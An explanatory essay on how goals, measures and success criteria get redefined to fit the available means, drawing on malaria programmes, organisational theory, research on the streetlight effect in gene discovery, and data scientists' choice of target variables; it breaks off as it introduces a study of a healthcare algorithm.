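# How goals get redefined to fit the available means, and what this does to judgements of success

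## Purposes, goals, measures and means

Goal redefinition is a change in a goal, or in how people measure or judge it, that brings it closer to what the available means can deliver. Governments, charities, engineering firms, clinical researchers and machine-learning developers all do it. A health ministry that cannot reduce deaths may start counting the clinics it opens instead. A project team that has missed its schedule may get a new one and meet that. People judge success by comparing a result with a standard, so changing the standard can turn a failure into a success even if the result stays the same.

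### From purpose to criterion of success

The *purpose* of a piece of work is the outcome people want it to achieve in the world, such as fewer deaths from malaria. The *stated goal* is the version of that purpose they write down or announce. The *measure* is the quantity they record to show progress towards the stated goal, and the *target* is the level the measure must reach by a given date. The *criterion of success* is the rule for declaring the result a success or a failure. The *means* are the tools, data, skills, money and powers available for the work.

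Something can be lost at every step. A measure is often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something hard to observe. Even a count of malaria deaths is a proxy where many people die at home and no doctor records the cause. OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for aid agencies and increasingly for domestic policy, treats every indicator as "approximate only", however accurate the assessment. (The glossary reserves "goal" for the higher-order objective and uses "intervention purpose" for the stated or implied objectives, which is nearly the reverse of their use here.) A proxy can also get worse with use, because a measure tends to stop tracking the purpose once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law).

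In *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, the philosopher Karin Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) calls the step from a broad goal to a specific one operationalisation, and says that a sub-goal operationalises a primary goal when it adds information about either what would count as reaching the primary goal or how to pursue it. The United Nations aim of improving maternal health got a sub-goal of the first kind, to cut the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters. Her example of the second kind comes from gender equality in working life, where the sub-goal was for every firm with more than ten employees to have an equality plan by 2010. A firm can have a plan without having equality, so even at this step a means can replace the end.

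Edvardsson Björnberg argues that a good sub-goal must do more than add information. In her example, a police department wants to solve more violent crimes. It operationalises this as raising the percentage of sex crimes solved, and operationalises that in turn as removing from the list any sex crime still unsolved after three weeks. Each step gives officers clearer instructions than the one before, but removing unsolved cases raises the percentage by shrinking the denominator, even if the police solve no more crimes. She therefore adds a requirement of relevance, that reaching the sub-goal should contribute in some way to reaching the primary goal.

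Limited means can affect the choice of goal, measure, target and criterion of success. People with one good tool tend to state goals that the tool can reach, a habit known as the law of the instrument. Existing data often determine the measure. If only hospitals report deaths, for example, only hospital deaths are counted. The budget shapes the target, which the OECD explicitly defines as a value on an indicator that people expect to reach by a specific time "with available resources". The criterion of success is also open to choice, because there are several respectable ones. OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) traces the standard list (relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability) back to principles of 1991. An efficient programme can have very little impact, and whoever writes the final report can decide whether to put efficiency or impact first.

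### A district with only bed nets

In an invented district, malaria kills 1,000 people a year. A programme sets out to cut deaths to 500. It has no drugs, clinics or spraying teams, only bed nets. It soon restates its goal as distributing 200,000 nets. It delivers 210,000, and deaths fall to 900.

The programme has reached 105% of its new goal and 20% of the planned reduction in deaths, which fell by 100 rather than 500. Both percentages are correct, so an annual report that included only the 105% would contain no false statement.

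The net goal was reasonable, since nets do prevent malaria and somebody presumably believed that enough of them would prevent the intended number of deaths. If 200,000 nets were supposed to avert 500 deaths, the programme was assuming one death averted for every 400 nets. The actual figure for the year was one for every 2,100, even if the whole fall in deaths is credited to nets. This was the most useful thing the programme could have learnt that year, because it bears on whether to buy more nets or look for something else, but a programme that tracks only nets delivered cannot find it out.

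Real programmes face the same gap between nets and deaths. CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain* reports 181 million distributed nets and an estimated 610,000 deaths in 2024. A net may prevent fewer deaths than planners assumed partly because mosquitoes have become resistant to pyrethroids, a class of insecticide used on nets. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts 48 countries with confirmed resistance and warns that it is making treated nets less effective. The number of nets can therefore hold steady or rise while each one protects less.

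A fall in deaths needs careful interpretation too, because it may have little to do with the nets. Burkina Faso reported 44% fewer malaria deaths in 2025 than in 2024, a drop from around 3,500 to just under 2,000. In allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), an article by the charity Malaria Consortium, the charity's country director credits the combined efforts of everyone involved in malaria control. Any one of those contributors could claim the whole fall in its own annual report. Headline figures can also easily be wrong. The article gives the drop among children under five as almost 60%, but its own numbers, from over 2,200 to around 1,300, make it about 41%.

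### Four kinds of change

Besides replacing deaths with nets in its goal, the district programme could have brought the goal within reach by narrowing the scope, lowering the level, or moving the date or the baseline (the starting value for measuring progress). The table applies each change to the same year, with 210,000 nets delivered and 900 deaths. It also assumes that nets went mostly to villages near the main road, where deaths fell from 200 to 120.

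| Change | Goal after the change | Verdict on the same year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cut deaths from 1,000 to 500 | 20% of the planned reduction |
| Narrowing the scope | Cut deaths in the roadside villages from 200 to 100 | 80% of the planned reduction |
| Lowering the level | Cut deaths from 1,000 to 900 | 100% of the planned reduction |
| Replacing an outcome with an activity | Distribute 200,000 nets | 105% of the goal |
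| Moving the date | Cut deaths to 500, but five years later | No verdict yet |
| Moving the baseline | Halve deaths from the 1,200 of an earlier epidemic year | 50% of the planned reduction |

The changes differ in how much they hide. Lowering the level is the easiest to detect, because anyone who finds the old number can compare it with the new one. With a narrower scope, the programme still counts deaths, which has some value, but it leaves out 780 of the 900 people who died because they lived away from the road. Moving the date delays the judgement of success, perhaps until nobody remembers the first deadline. A new baseline is harder to spot than a new level, because the goal can keep its wording ("halve malaria deaths") while the starting number changes.

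Replacing an outcome with an activity goes further than the other changes, because the verdict no longer depends on deaths at all. Had deaths risen to 1,100, the programme would still have met 105% of its goal. The OECD glossary helps to explain why such a goal is attractive. It distinguishes activities (the work itself), outputs (the products and services that result) and outcomes (the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs), and it notes that outputs are "within the control of the implementing team". Distributing nets is an activity and a delivered net is an output, and a competent team with a budget can more or less guarantee both. Whether children stop dying, which is the outcome, also depends on mosquitoes, rain, clinics and whether families hang the nets up.

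The boundary between outputs and outcomes is less firm than these definitions suggest. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guidance note from a training and research organisation for charities, says that some definitions count early changes, such as what people know after a training course, as outputs. It says there is no universal solution, and that staff may interpret the terms inconsistently even in organisations with very clear guidelines. "Households sleeping under a net" could count as either an output or an outcome. A programme can therefore drift from outcomes towards activities over a few reporting cycles without anyone deciding that it should.

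### What goal redefinition is not

In a plain failure, the goal stays the same. If the district programme had kept its target of 500 deaths and reported 900, it would have failed, and everyone could have seen by how much. The global malaria strategy is a real example. WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025) says the strategy calls for cuts in case incidence and death rates of at least 75% by 2025 and 90% by 2030, against a 2015 baseline. The death rate fell from 14.9 per 100,000 people at risk in 2015 to 13.8 in 2024. WHO compares the 2024 rate with a target of 4.5 and describes progress as far off track. Calculated as in the district example, the fall was about a tenth of what was planned.

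The number of deaths rose over the same years, from 578,000 to 610,000, even though the death rate fell by about 7%, because the population at risk grew faster than the rate fell. An agency could therefore have claimed progress only if it had promised a lower rate. The strategy specified rates in advance, and switching to the number of deaths would not have made the result look better. Had the strategy said only "reduce malaria mortality", someone could have waited until 2025 to choose between the two measures.

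A programme may also change a goal because it discovers that the goal was mistaken. Suppose a check of the district's records shows that other fevers caused 400 of the original 1,000 deaths. Malaria was then killing 600 people a year, so a target of 500 is far too modest and the programme ought to change it. It would be changing the target because of what it learnt about the deaths, not because it lacked drugs or clinics. A programme that reaches 500 deaths and then aims for 250 also changes its goal, but moves it further from what its means can easily achieve.

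A rough way to separate most of these cases is to ask whether the programme would have made the same change with the means to reach the old goal. With plenty of drugs, clinics and spraying teams, it would hardly have restated its goal as a number of nets, but it would still have corrected the misdiagnosed fevers. The test can be hard to apply, because a team that is falling short has a strong reason to decide that its goal was mistaken, and sometimes it will be right.

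People may redefine a goal deliberately or without noticing. The director of a malaria programme might rewrite its goal knowing that the programme would have failed by the old one. But if the monthly report form has a column for bed nets distributed and none for malaria deaths, staff who fill it in for two years may come to think their job is distributing nets.

Edvardsson Björnberg counts attainability among the four properties that help a goal to bring about its own achievement, along with precision, evaluability and the power to motivate. A goal is attainable if people can at least approach it. On this view, adjusting a goal to the available means is sometimes competent planning rather than a mistake. But she also thinks a goal misses the point of goal-setting if people would have reached it without adopting it. A target of 900 malaria deaths would be such a goal if deaths in the district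 were already set to fall to 900 before the first net arrived.

Her paper raises a more serious problem for the idea that a purpose comes first and a goal later departs from it. Edvardsson Björnberg argues that the standard account, in which people settle their ends and then choose means, fits practice badly. Primary goals, she says, are often vague and poorly understood until somebody works out the sub-goals, which then give the primary goal much of its meaning. Sweden's environmental objective of "a good built environment" had sub-goals on noise, gravel extraction, waste, cultural heritage and indoor environments. Critics objected that these left out security and accessibility. It is hard to call those omissions a retreat from an earlier and clearer purpose, since the sub-goals were part of how people found out what the purpose was. The means can even change what people want. She cites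 the left-wing argument that pension systems which require citizens to invest part of their income create an "investment culture", giving them new interests and goals.

The idea of goal redefinition still applies, but to fewer cases. When a purpose is as open as a good built environment, claiming that it was redefined requires evidence that people once meant something more definite by it. The malaria programme did have a definite goal for the number of deaths before it ordered any nets.

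### A short history of the idea

In sociology, Robert Merton described in 1940 how officials come to treat the rules of their office as ends in themselves, an example of goal displacement. In policy analysis, Aaron Wildavsky wrote in the 1970s about agencies that replace objectives they cannot reach with ones they can. In the philosophy of science, Larry Laudan proposed in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) to judge scientific progress by the problems that theories solve. He later explained in *Philosophy of Progress* that philosophers had credited science with several goals, each supposedly achievable by only one means, and that those means "are not available to us".

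## Choosing problems that the available tools can solve

Some goals never need redefining, because people chose them with their tools already in mind. The invented malaria programme began with a goal about the number of deaths and only later switched to the number of nets. A charity founded by net manufacturers might start with nets, so there would be no earlier, harder goal to compare with its current one. Here the tools shape the goal before anyone writes it down, by affecting which problems people notice and where they look for answers.

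### The hammer and the streetlight

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan named the law of the instrument in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He wrote that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding, and that it is unsurprising that scientists formulate problems so as to need just the techniques they are good at. The organisation theorist Karl Weick quoted this passage at the head of a chapter on laboratory experiments. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its nurses leave. A survey researcher will probably ask them, and an economist will probably look at their pay. Both may learn something true, but the question has become "what do nurses say about leaving?" or "how does leaving vary with wages?", and neither researcher is likely to think of that as a change of goal.

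Kaplan also tells the story of a drunk man looking under a street lamp for a house key he dropped some distance away. When someone asks why he isn't looking where he dropped it, he answers that it is lighter under the lamp. Researchers now call this the streetlight effect. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) describes it as a type of observational bias caused by people's tendency to search where searching is easier.

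The boy with a hammer decides what needs doing based on what he can hammer. The drunk who looks for his key under the streetlight still wants the key and would recognise it, so he will at least notice that he is failing. Most of the good evidence concerns the drunk's mistake, which is the less serious one for anyone trying to judge success.

Even that mistake can be hard to identify from the outside. *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* examines PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers. It found that open-access (free-to-read) journals were 33% more prevalent there than in the global total, which suggested that critics were reading whatever was free. The effect disappeared after the researchers normalised the figures.

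### Solutions in search of problems

Kaplan's boy has both the tool and the problem, but in an organisation they often belong to different people, and a third person may make the decision. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) modelled what happens when these people meet. Their model describes "organized anarchies", which are organisations with inconsistent preferences, methods that their own members don't understand, and participants who come and go. Universities were their main example, though they thought almost any organisation behaves like this some of the time.

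In the usual account of a decision, somebody notices a problem, lists the alternatives, compares their consequences with the organisation's objectives and chooses. Cohen and colleagues instead describe four separate streams:

- Problems are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organisation, from pay to ideology.
- Solutions are somebody's product, and they exist whether or not anyone has a problem for them.
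- Participants have other demands on their time, so who turns up to a decision depends partly on what else is going on.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as signing a contract or filling a post.

Each occasion for a decision is like a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have. The decision depends heavily on timing, because a problem can be paired with a solution only if both are in the same can at the same time.

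The stream of solutions matters most for the choice of goals. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which they call "an answer actively looking for a question". The people who look for that question include a salesman who needs customers and a department that needs to justify the cost of a computer it has already bought. If the head of that department attends a meeting about late salary payments, the late payments may become a computing problem. If the head of personnel attends instead, they may become a staffing problem. Cohen and colleagues add that people in organisations often don't know what the question is until they know the answer.

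Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to see how such a process might behave. Each run had ten choices, ten decision makers and twenty problems, and lasted twenty periods. Each problem took a certain amount of energy to solve, and each decision maker brought some energy every period. The simulated organisation made a choice once the energy spent on it covered the total required by the problems attached to it. In each period, decision makers and problems moved to whichever choice open to them seemed closest to completion. They varied the workload, the distribution of energy and the rules about who and what could enter each choice. Combining these variations with different orders of arrival gave 324 runs.

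A choice could end in three ways. In *resolution*, it solved the problems attached to it. In *oversight*, decision makers finished it quickly, before any problem arrived. In *flight*, the problems moved to a more attractive choice, which allowed the original decision to go through.

On average, the simulated organisations made 9.0 of their 10 choices but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. About 40% of choices resolved any problems. Even that figure is slightly generous, because Cohen and colleagues counted a choice as resolving problems if some of its problems left and it solved the rest. The organisations had in principle enough energy to solve every problem, even under the heaviest load, so a simple shortage of energy does not explain the result. When any problem could attach to any choice, 26% of choices resolved problems, compared with 58% when each choice accepted only its own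 two problems. Important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve anything.

In one arrangement, any problem could attach to any choice, but each choice had its own single decision maker. The organisation made virtually all its decisions and solved virtually none of its problems. Someone who judged it by the number of decisions it made would have thought it was doing very well.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that the 1972 program contains no separate population of solutions. It has only a coefficient that scales down everyone's energy, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.6 in every period of the main runs. The program therefore cannot simulate solutions looking for problems, which is the most interesting part of the theory. The 40% figure supports the claim that organisations can decide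 a great deal without solving much, but it has no bearing on whether available solutions determine which problems people take up. For evidence that they do, Cohen and colleagues relied on studies of real universities.

Later work mostly supports the part they did simulate. Fioretti and Lomi rebuilt the model and found that its basic insights held over a wide range of settings, though a few of the original conclusions were artefacts of the program. In another reconstruction, Computational Model Library's *The Garbage Can Model*, members of the organisation can also pass difficult problems to colleagues. Most decisions still solve no problem, and people keep facing the same problems. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, replaced the simulated decision makers with human subjects and found that the strategy most of them used fitted the original model, though some behaved differently.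 Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, say that people often invoke the garbage can account but rarely study it. They also note the criticism that it is a metaphor rather than a model, which seems fair for the claim about solutions.

### How accurate data can narrow a search

The garbage can model assumes a good deal of confusion, but Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that a group can miss the best project even if everyone is rational and all the data are accurate. The study is a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, revised in June 2025, and has not been peer reviewed.

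In their model, several agents choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In each of two periods, the agents choose in turn, and they can see which projects others have picked but not what those projects are worth. At the end of the period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone picked. Agents who pick the same project each get its full value, and an agent's total payoff is the sum over both periods.

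In one example, five agents choose among five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.2, so an unknown project is worth 3 on average. With no data, all the projects look alike. An agent loses nothing by picking one that nobody else has picked, and the group learns more that way, so the five agents try all five projects. Each expects to earn 3 in the first period.

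In the second period everyone moves to the best project they have found. The chance that at least one of the five is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The chance that all five are worthless is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which leaves a 25% chance that the best project is worth 5. The second period is therefore worth about 0.672 × 10 + 0.250 × 5 = 7.97 to each agent. Adding the 3 from the first period gives 10.97.

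Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 5. An agent can pick it twice and get 10 for certain. Exploring instead means giving up 5 in the first period for an average of 3, a loss of 2. In return, the agent has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 to its second-period payoff, an expected gain of 1. The expected gain is smaller than the loss, so nobody explores. Each agent gets 10, and the group has no chance of finding a project worth 10.

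| What everyone knows at the start | Each agent's expected total | Chance that the group finds a best project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.97 | 67% |
| The location of one worthless project | 10.30 | 59% |
| The location of one middling project | 10.00 | 0% |
| The location of one best project | 20.00 | 100% |

Oddly, the agents do better when they know about a worthless project than when they know about a middling one. None of them choose the worthless project, so they all keep exploring.

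In deciding whether to explore, each agent ignores the benefit to the others. One explorer loses 2, but the expected gain of 1 in the second period goes to all five agents, so the group gains 5. If four agents explored while the fifth took the middling project, the average total would be about 11.35, the same as if one of the five projects were middling and nobody knew it. (The 10.97 is lower because it covers every possible set of five projects, including sets with no middling project.) So the harm comes from free riding rather than from knowing about the middling project, as each agent has good reason to leave the exploring to someone else.

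More generally, suppose the middling project is worth *M*, a best project is worth *H*, and an unknown project is worth *E* on average and has a chance *p* of being a best one. Exploration stops when *M* − *E* is greater than *p*(*H* − *M*). In the example, these are 2 and 1. Stopping leaves the group worse off than having no data if 2*M* is less than each agent would have expected without the data. In the example, 2*M* is 10 and each agent would have expected 10.97.

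With everything else in the example fixed, both conditions hold only if the middling project is worth between 4 and about 5.63, a fairly narrow range. Below 4, an agent would rather explore. Above about 5.63, the group still never finds a best project, but settling for the middling one is better than having no data. Hoelzemann and colleagues conclude that the effect needs moderately skewed payoffs, with best projects rare enough to deter an individual from exploring but common enough to make exploring worthwhile for the group.

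### Gems in a laboratory

The researchers tested the model in an online experiment in December 2024, with 180 participants from the student pool of a Vienna laboratory. In each round, groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of holding a ruby and a 20% chance of holding a diamond. Some groups started with no information, and others could see what one mountain contained. One set of gem values (topaz 1, ruby 6, diamond 11) was the same as in the worked example, but with one added to each payoff.

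Showing a group a ruby, a middling prize, lowered its payoff by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56%, compared with showing it nothing. Groups with no information found a diamond in every round that contained one, while groups that had seen a ruby did so in 46% of such rounds. That is still far more often than in the model, where nobody who knows about a middling project explores at all. Participants who were less averse to risk were more likely to ignore the ruby and search elsewhere.

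Groups that saw a ruby earned more in the first period than groups that saw nothing, but lost more than that advantage in the second. Anyone who stopped the experiment after one period would have concluded that the information helped.

Competition weakened the effect. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a version in which only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Showing a ruby then reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, a borderline significant result. It had no clear effect on payoffs. When only the first player to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, a ruby made no difference to exploration, since the five players had to spread out over the five mountains anyway.

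### Genes and mice

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked outside the laboratory, at the search for genes that cause disease. Humans have over 19,000 protein-coding genes, and a researcher can follow up a gene that already has some link to a disease or try a new one. Research on Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, concentrated on a gene called APOA1 after a moderate link emerged in 1982. The real cause is mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which a scientist identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, early studies found only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

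Two hand-picked diseases are weak evidence, so the researchers used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They graded the bottom 60% of scores as low, the next 30% as medium and the top 10% as high, and treated the discovery of a high-scoring gene as a breakthrough. For each disease, they then looked at the highest-scoring gene known by 2000 and at what scientists found up to 2019.

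The paper's abstract and introduction report that, across 3,864 diseases, those with a medium early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and that a medium lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years. The main results are smaller, at 10.5 points and 1.7 years across 4,760 diseases. The larger figures match a check restricted to diseases with more than 25 publications, so the smaller ones are safer to quote.

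The effect on breakthroughs is also rather sensitive to definitions. It loses statistical significance if Hoelzemann and colleagues include diseases with only six publications, count only the top 5% of scores as breakthroughs, or end the early period in 1995. In all of these versions, however, scientists tried fewer new genes per paper when a disease had a medium early lead. When Hoelzemann and colleagues followed diseases year by year, exploration of new genes fell by 24% of its average level after the first medium discovery. The evidence that early leads narrow the search is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent breakthroughs.

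The early lead may not have caused the narrowing. Some diseases may have several moderately important genes and no very important one, in which case researchers would find a medium gene early and never have a breakthrough, however widely they searched. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affects the suspected cause (here, finding a medium gene early) and can affect the outcome only through it.

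Their instrument comes from laboratory mice. It is cheaper to study a human gene if mice have a version of it, and such genes appear in the scientific literature about 2.6 years earlier than others. For each disease, the researchers calculated what share of the candidate genes with a mouse version were of medium value. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. If the share is high, scientists who start with the convenient genes are more likely to find a medium-value one early. The argument is that this happens because mice are convenient, not because of anything else about the disease. Using only this source of variation, the researchers estimated the effect of early medium-value leads on later discoveries.

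The results are in the same direction but far larger, with breakthroughs 60 points less likely and almost 16 years later. These numbers are hard to use because the comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already found a high-scoring gene by 2000. The instrument is also open to doubt, because a disease with many medium genes among those shared with mice may have fewer important genes to find, which is the problem the instrument was meant to remove. And the DisGeNET score gives extra credit for evidence from mice and rats, so it depends partly on how convenient a gene is to study.

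When the analysis is restricted to diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, where there was certainly something to find, the estimated delay falls to about nine months and is not statistically significant. Exploration was still lower in the first five years after 2000.

The gene data provide weaker evidence about competition than the experiment does. A medium lead made a breakthrough 17 points less likely among diseases with the fewest investigators, but had no significant effect among those with the most. However, the estimates for crowded fields are too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and the estimated delay was similar in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

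### When it makes sense to search where the light is

Researchers seldom know where the answer is, so it can be sensible to start looking where their tools work. The drunk who searches for his key under a streetlight is foolish because he knows he dropped it elsewhere.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the key is under the lamp and a 70% chance that it is in the dark. An hour's search will find it 90% of the time if it is under the lamp, but only 20% of the time if it is in the dark. The first hour has a 27% chance of success under the lamp and 14% in the dark, so the man should start under the lamp even though the key is probably elsewhere. If he fails, the chance that the key is under the lamp drops to about 4%. He should then move to the dark, where another hour has a 19% chance of success, compared with less than 4% under the lamp.

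Choosing a problem because the available tools can solve it may be reasonable at first and become a mistake later. Some entrepreneurs deliberately start from the means they have, and this isn't necessarily a mistake.

In Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, the agents never make a mistake of this kind. Each makes the best choice available to her, but staying with the middling project still harms the group. Besides a tempting project, this requires that agents can profit from other people's discoveries, since otherwise they would gain nothing by waiting. It also requires that nobody can organise the exploring or pay for it, and that the future is short. If the worked example lasted four periods instead of two, an explorer would lose 2 once and expect to gain 1 in each of the next three periods. Even a selfish agent would then rather explore than have nobody do it, though she might still hope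 that someone else would go first.

Real scientists face some of these conditions. A geneticist whose grant ends in two years has good reason to work on a gene that is sure to produce a paper, and she can switch to a better one when a colleague finds it. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects in science get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first, so the penalty for arriving late may be modest.

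They recommend public funding for broad surveys such as the Human Genome Project, which show researchers the whole field instead of only one part of it. They also see value in delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is very good. The case for withholding results seems weaker, because in the worked example, paying four agents to explore would produce the same average as hiding the middling project from them, and would keep the data available to anyone else who needed it.

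### From a narrow search to a different goal

The gene study shows a narrowed search but not a redefined goal. Researchers who worked on APOA1 could still have been looking for the cause of Tangier disease, in which case they would have counted the discovery of ABCA1 as a success. DisGeNET records which genes scientists studied, not their stated goals. They would have redefined the goal if they had replaced "find the cause of Tangier disease" with something like "understand the role of APOA1 in cholesterol", which a laboratory could achieve without finding the cause. This could plausibly have happened as people built careers and laboratories around a gene, but Hoelzemann and colleagues did not measure it.

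Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* describes drugs that made heartbeats more regular and became standard treatment for heart-attack patients in the United States. Doctors could measure an irregular heartbeat immediately, while the effect on survival took longer to see. A regular heartbeat had been a means of keeping people alive, but doctors came to treat it as the sign that the treatment worked, so readings from heart monitors gave them a reason to think they had succeeded. In the early 1990s cardiologists realised that the drugs were killing patients. Developers of predictive models can make a similar substitution when they choose what to predict by looking at what their records already contain.

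## Turning a purpose into something a model can predict

A hospital's database records each patient's age, diagnoses, prescriptions and bills, but not how much help the patient will need next year. Developers who want a model to find the neediest patients must therefore choose something in the database to stand in for need before they can train the model.

Most predictive models of this kind take in *features*, which are facts about each case, such as a patient's age and past diagnoses. Developers train the model to predict a *target variable*, such as next year's bills. The recorded values of that variable for past cases are the *training labels*, and training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to them. Developers hold back some labelled cases as a *test set* to estimate how well the model will do on cases it has not seen.

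A broad purpose has to be turned into a target variable before a model can be trained, because training reduces the gap between predictions and labels. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. Being personable might be part of being good, but it is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer may settle for sales figures. The model then predicts how much each applicant will sell. The choice of target can be unfair to some groups even if the model works well. For instance, arrests are a racially biased record of who commits crimes, so a model that predicts arrests will reproduce the bias.

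### A project on car loans

Passi and Barocas followed one choice of target variable through several rounds. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit scores or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

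The business wanted to keep its dealers as customers, and its project manager thought better leads would persuade them to stay. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the potential buyer's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could arrange finance for the buyer. Since dealers had different approval processes, the task became matching each lead with the dealers most likely to arrange that finance.

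CarCorp had handled almost two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain. The data scientists said they could not match leads with dealers without this information, and told the business to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, the two teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They settled on credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. Federal law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but the company had score ranges for about 10% of its leads. The new task was to predict the range for the other 90%. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped: one supplier used 476–525 and another used 451–500. Business analysts then said, based on market research and some word of mouth, that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to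 get a loan. The data scientist could now ignore most of the ranges and sort leads into those above 500 and those below.

Even this version did not work. Too many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Adding free tax data for each zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not find out whether the data would help without paying first. Two months later the company halted the project.

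The step from quality to financing came out of discussions about the business, but the later changes followed from what the records contained. Passi and Barocas conclude that defining a data science problem also involves "making the objectives fit the data science process". CarCorp was still trying to improve its leads, but the two versions of the goal would have treated people differently. Under the matching version, CarCorp might have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people before, while under the threshold version it would not have sent that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas are unsure which is fairer, since matching would reproduce any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions.

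The criterion of success changed along with the target variable. When a business analyst explained why the project had failed, he said it was hard to separate bad credit scores from slightly better ones because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons. He was explaining why nobody could predict which side of the 500 threshold a score would fall on, which is a different question from why CarCorp could not send dealers better leads. If the model had worked, the team could have reported high accuracy without knowing whether any more dealers had renewed.

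This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the changes were especially visible, though they saw similar ones elsewhere in the company. The project failed, so it cannot show a team declaring success based on a substitute goal.

### What data scientists trade away

Data scientists elsewhere describe similar changes. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. They asked each to describe a past project and then to choose a target variable for a hypothetical one.

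The participants balanced five criteria. *Validity* is how well the target variable captures the concept they care about, and *predictive performance* is how closely the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. They also wanted the target to be simple, need few resources, and be usable in other places or institutions (portability).

They were more willing to compromise on validity than on predictive performance. Several had firm cut-offs for performance. One would continue with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their standards for validity depended on how high the stakes seemed and whether the team could compensate elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because performance comes down to a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. A team with a fixed standard for accuracy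 and a flexible one for validity will tend to replace meaningful targets that are hard to predict with less meaningful ones that are easier to predict.

One researcher who wanted to predict health complications from diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, but it proved hard to predict. The researcher replaced it with a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers in the dataset, both in practice and by definition. The model may therefore have been partly predicting kidney measurements from other kidney measurements. If so, some of its improved performance came from the choice of target. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

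Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy swapping, and they classify CarCorp's change of target the same way. They identify five strategies in all:

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target or method from earlier work | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions projects did |
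| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | Treating "work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades that test scores would predict |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney function instead of cardiovascular disease |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap outcome and checks it against a trusted but scarce one | Using performance in an early online lesson to stand in for a reading test |
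| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the same outcome | Revising the rules for identifying a disease in pets 20 to 30 times with a vet |

Copying an established choice can also go wrong. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool adopted the field's most prominent measure of accuracy. The model that did best on it almost never gave an essay the top mark of six, presumably because a five was usually closer to the human score. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get a six. The team switched to a measure that gave students some chance of getting one.

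The participants came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work. The interviews are good evidence that data scientists use these strategies, but they cannot show how common each one is or how often it produces a worse target.

### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-documented substitution of this kind comes from American healthcare. Hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to consider for them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

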